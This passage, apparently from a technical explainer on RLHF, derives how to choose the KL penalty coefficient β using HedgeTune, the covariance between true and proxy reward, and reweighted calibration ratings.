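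Accuracy can only be checked against true rewards, so HedgeTune, a procedure that Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a calibration set of responses with known true rewards to find the setting at which the true reward peaks. For the tilted policy, the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, r̂) as 1/β increases, where the covariance is taken over the policy's responses. The peak is where this covariance reaches zero. In the earlier example, where correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, this happens at β = 0.44, when correct and wrong answers have the same average score under the tilted policy.

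The same calculation can include a designer's other reasons for staying close to the reference policy. The KL divergence changes at the rate Var(r̂)/β as 1/β increases, so the best penalty must satisfy

β = β₀·Var(r̂)/Cov(r, r̂).

The penalty coefficient should be β₀ divided by the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward. In the normal model, the slope is always λ, which gives the shrinkage formula. With other kinds of error, the slope changes as training changes the policy, so a slope measured on the reference policy's responses can be wrong for the trained policy.

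Developers can reuse rated responses from the reference policy by weighting each in proportion to exp(r̂/β), but only if β is fairly large. The effective number of ratings is roughly the actual number divided by the coverage coefficient. In the normal model with σ = τ = 1, a thousand ratings give an effective number of about 135 at β = 1 and less than one at β = 0.5. To calibrate a weaker penalty, developers need new ratings of responses from policies trained close to that β.
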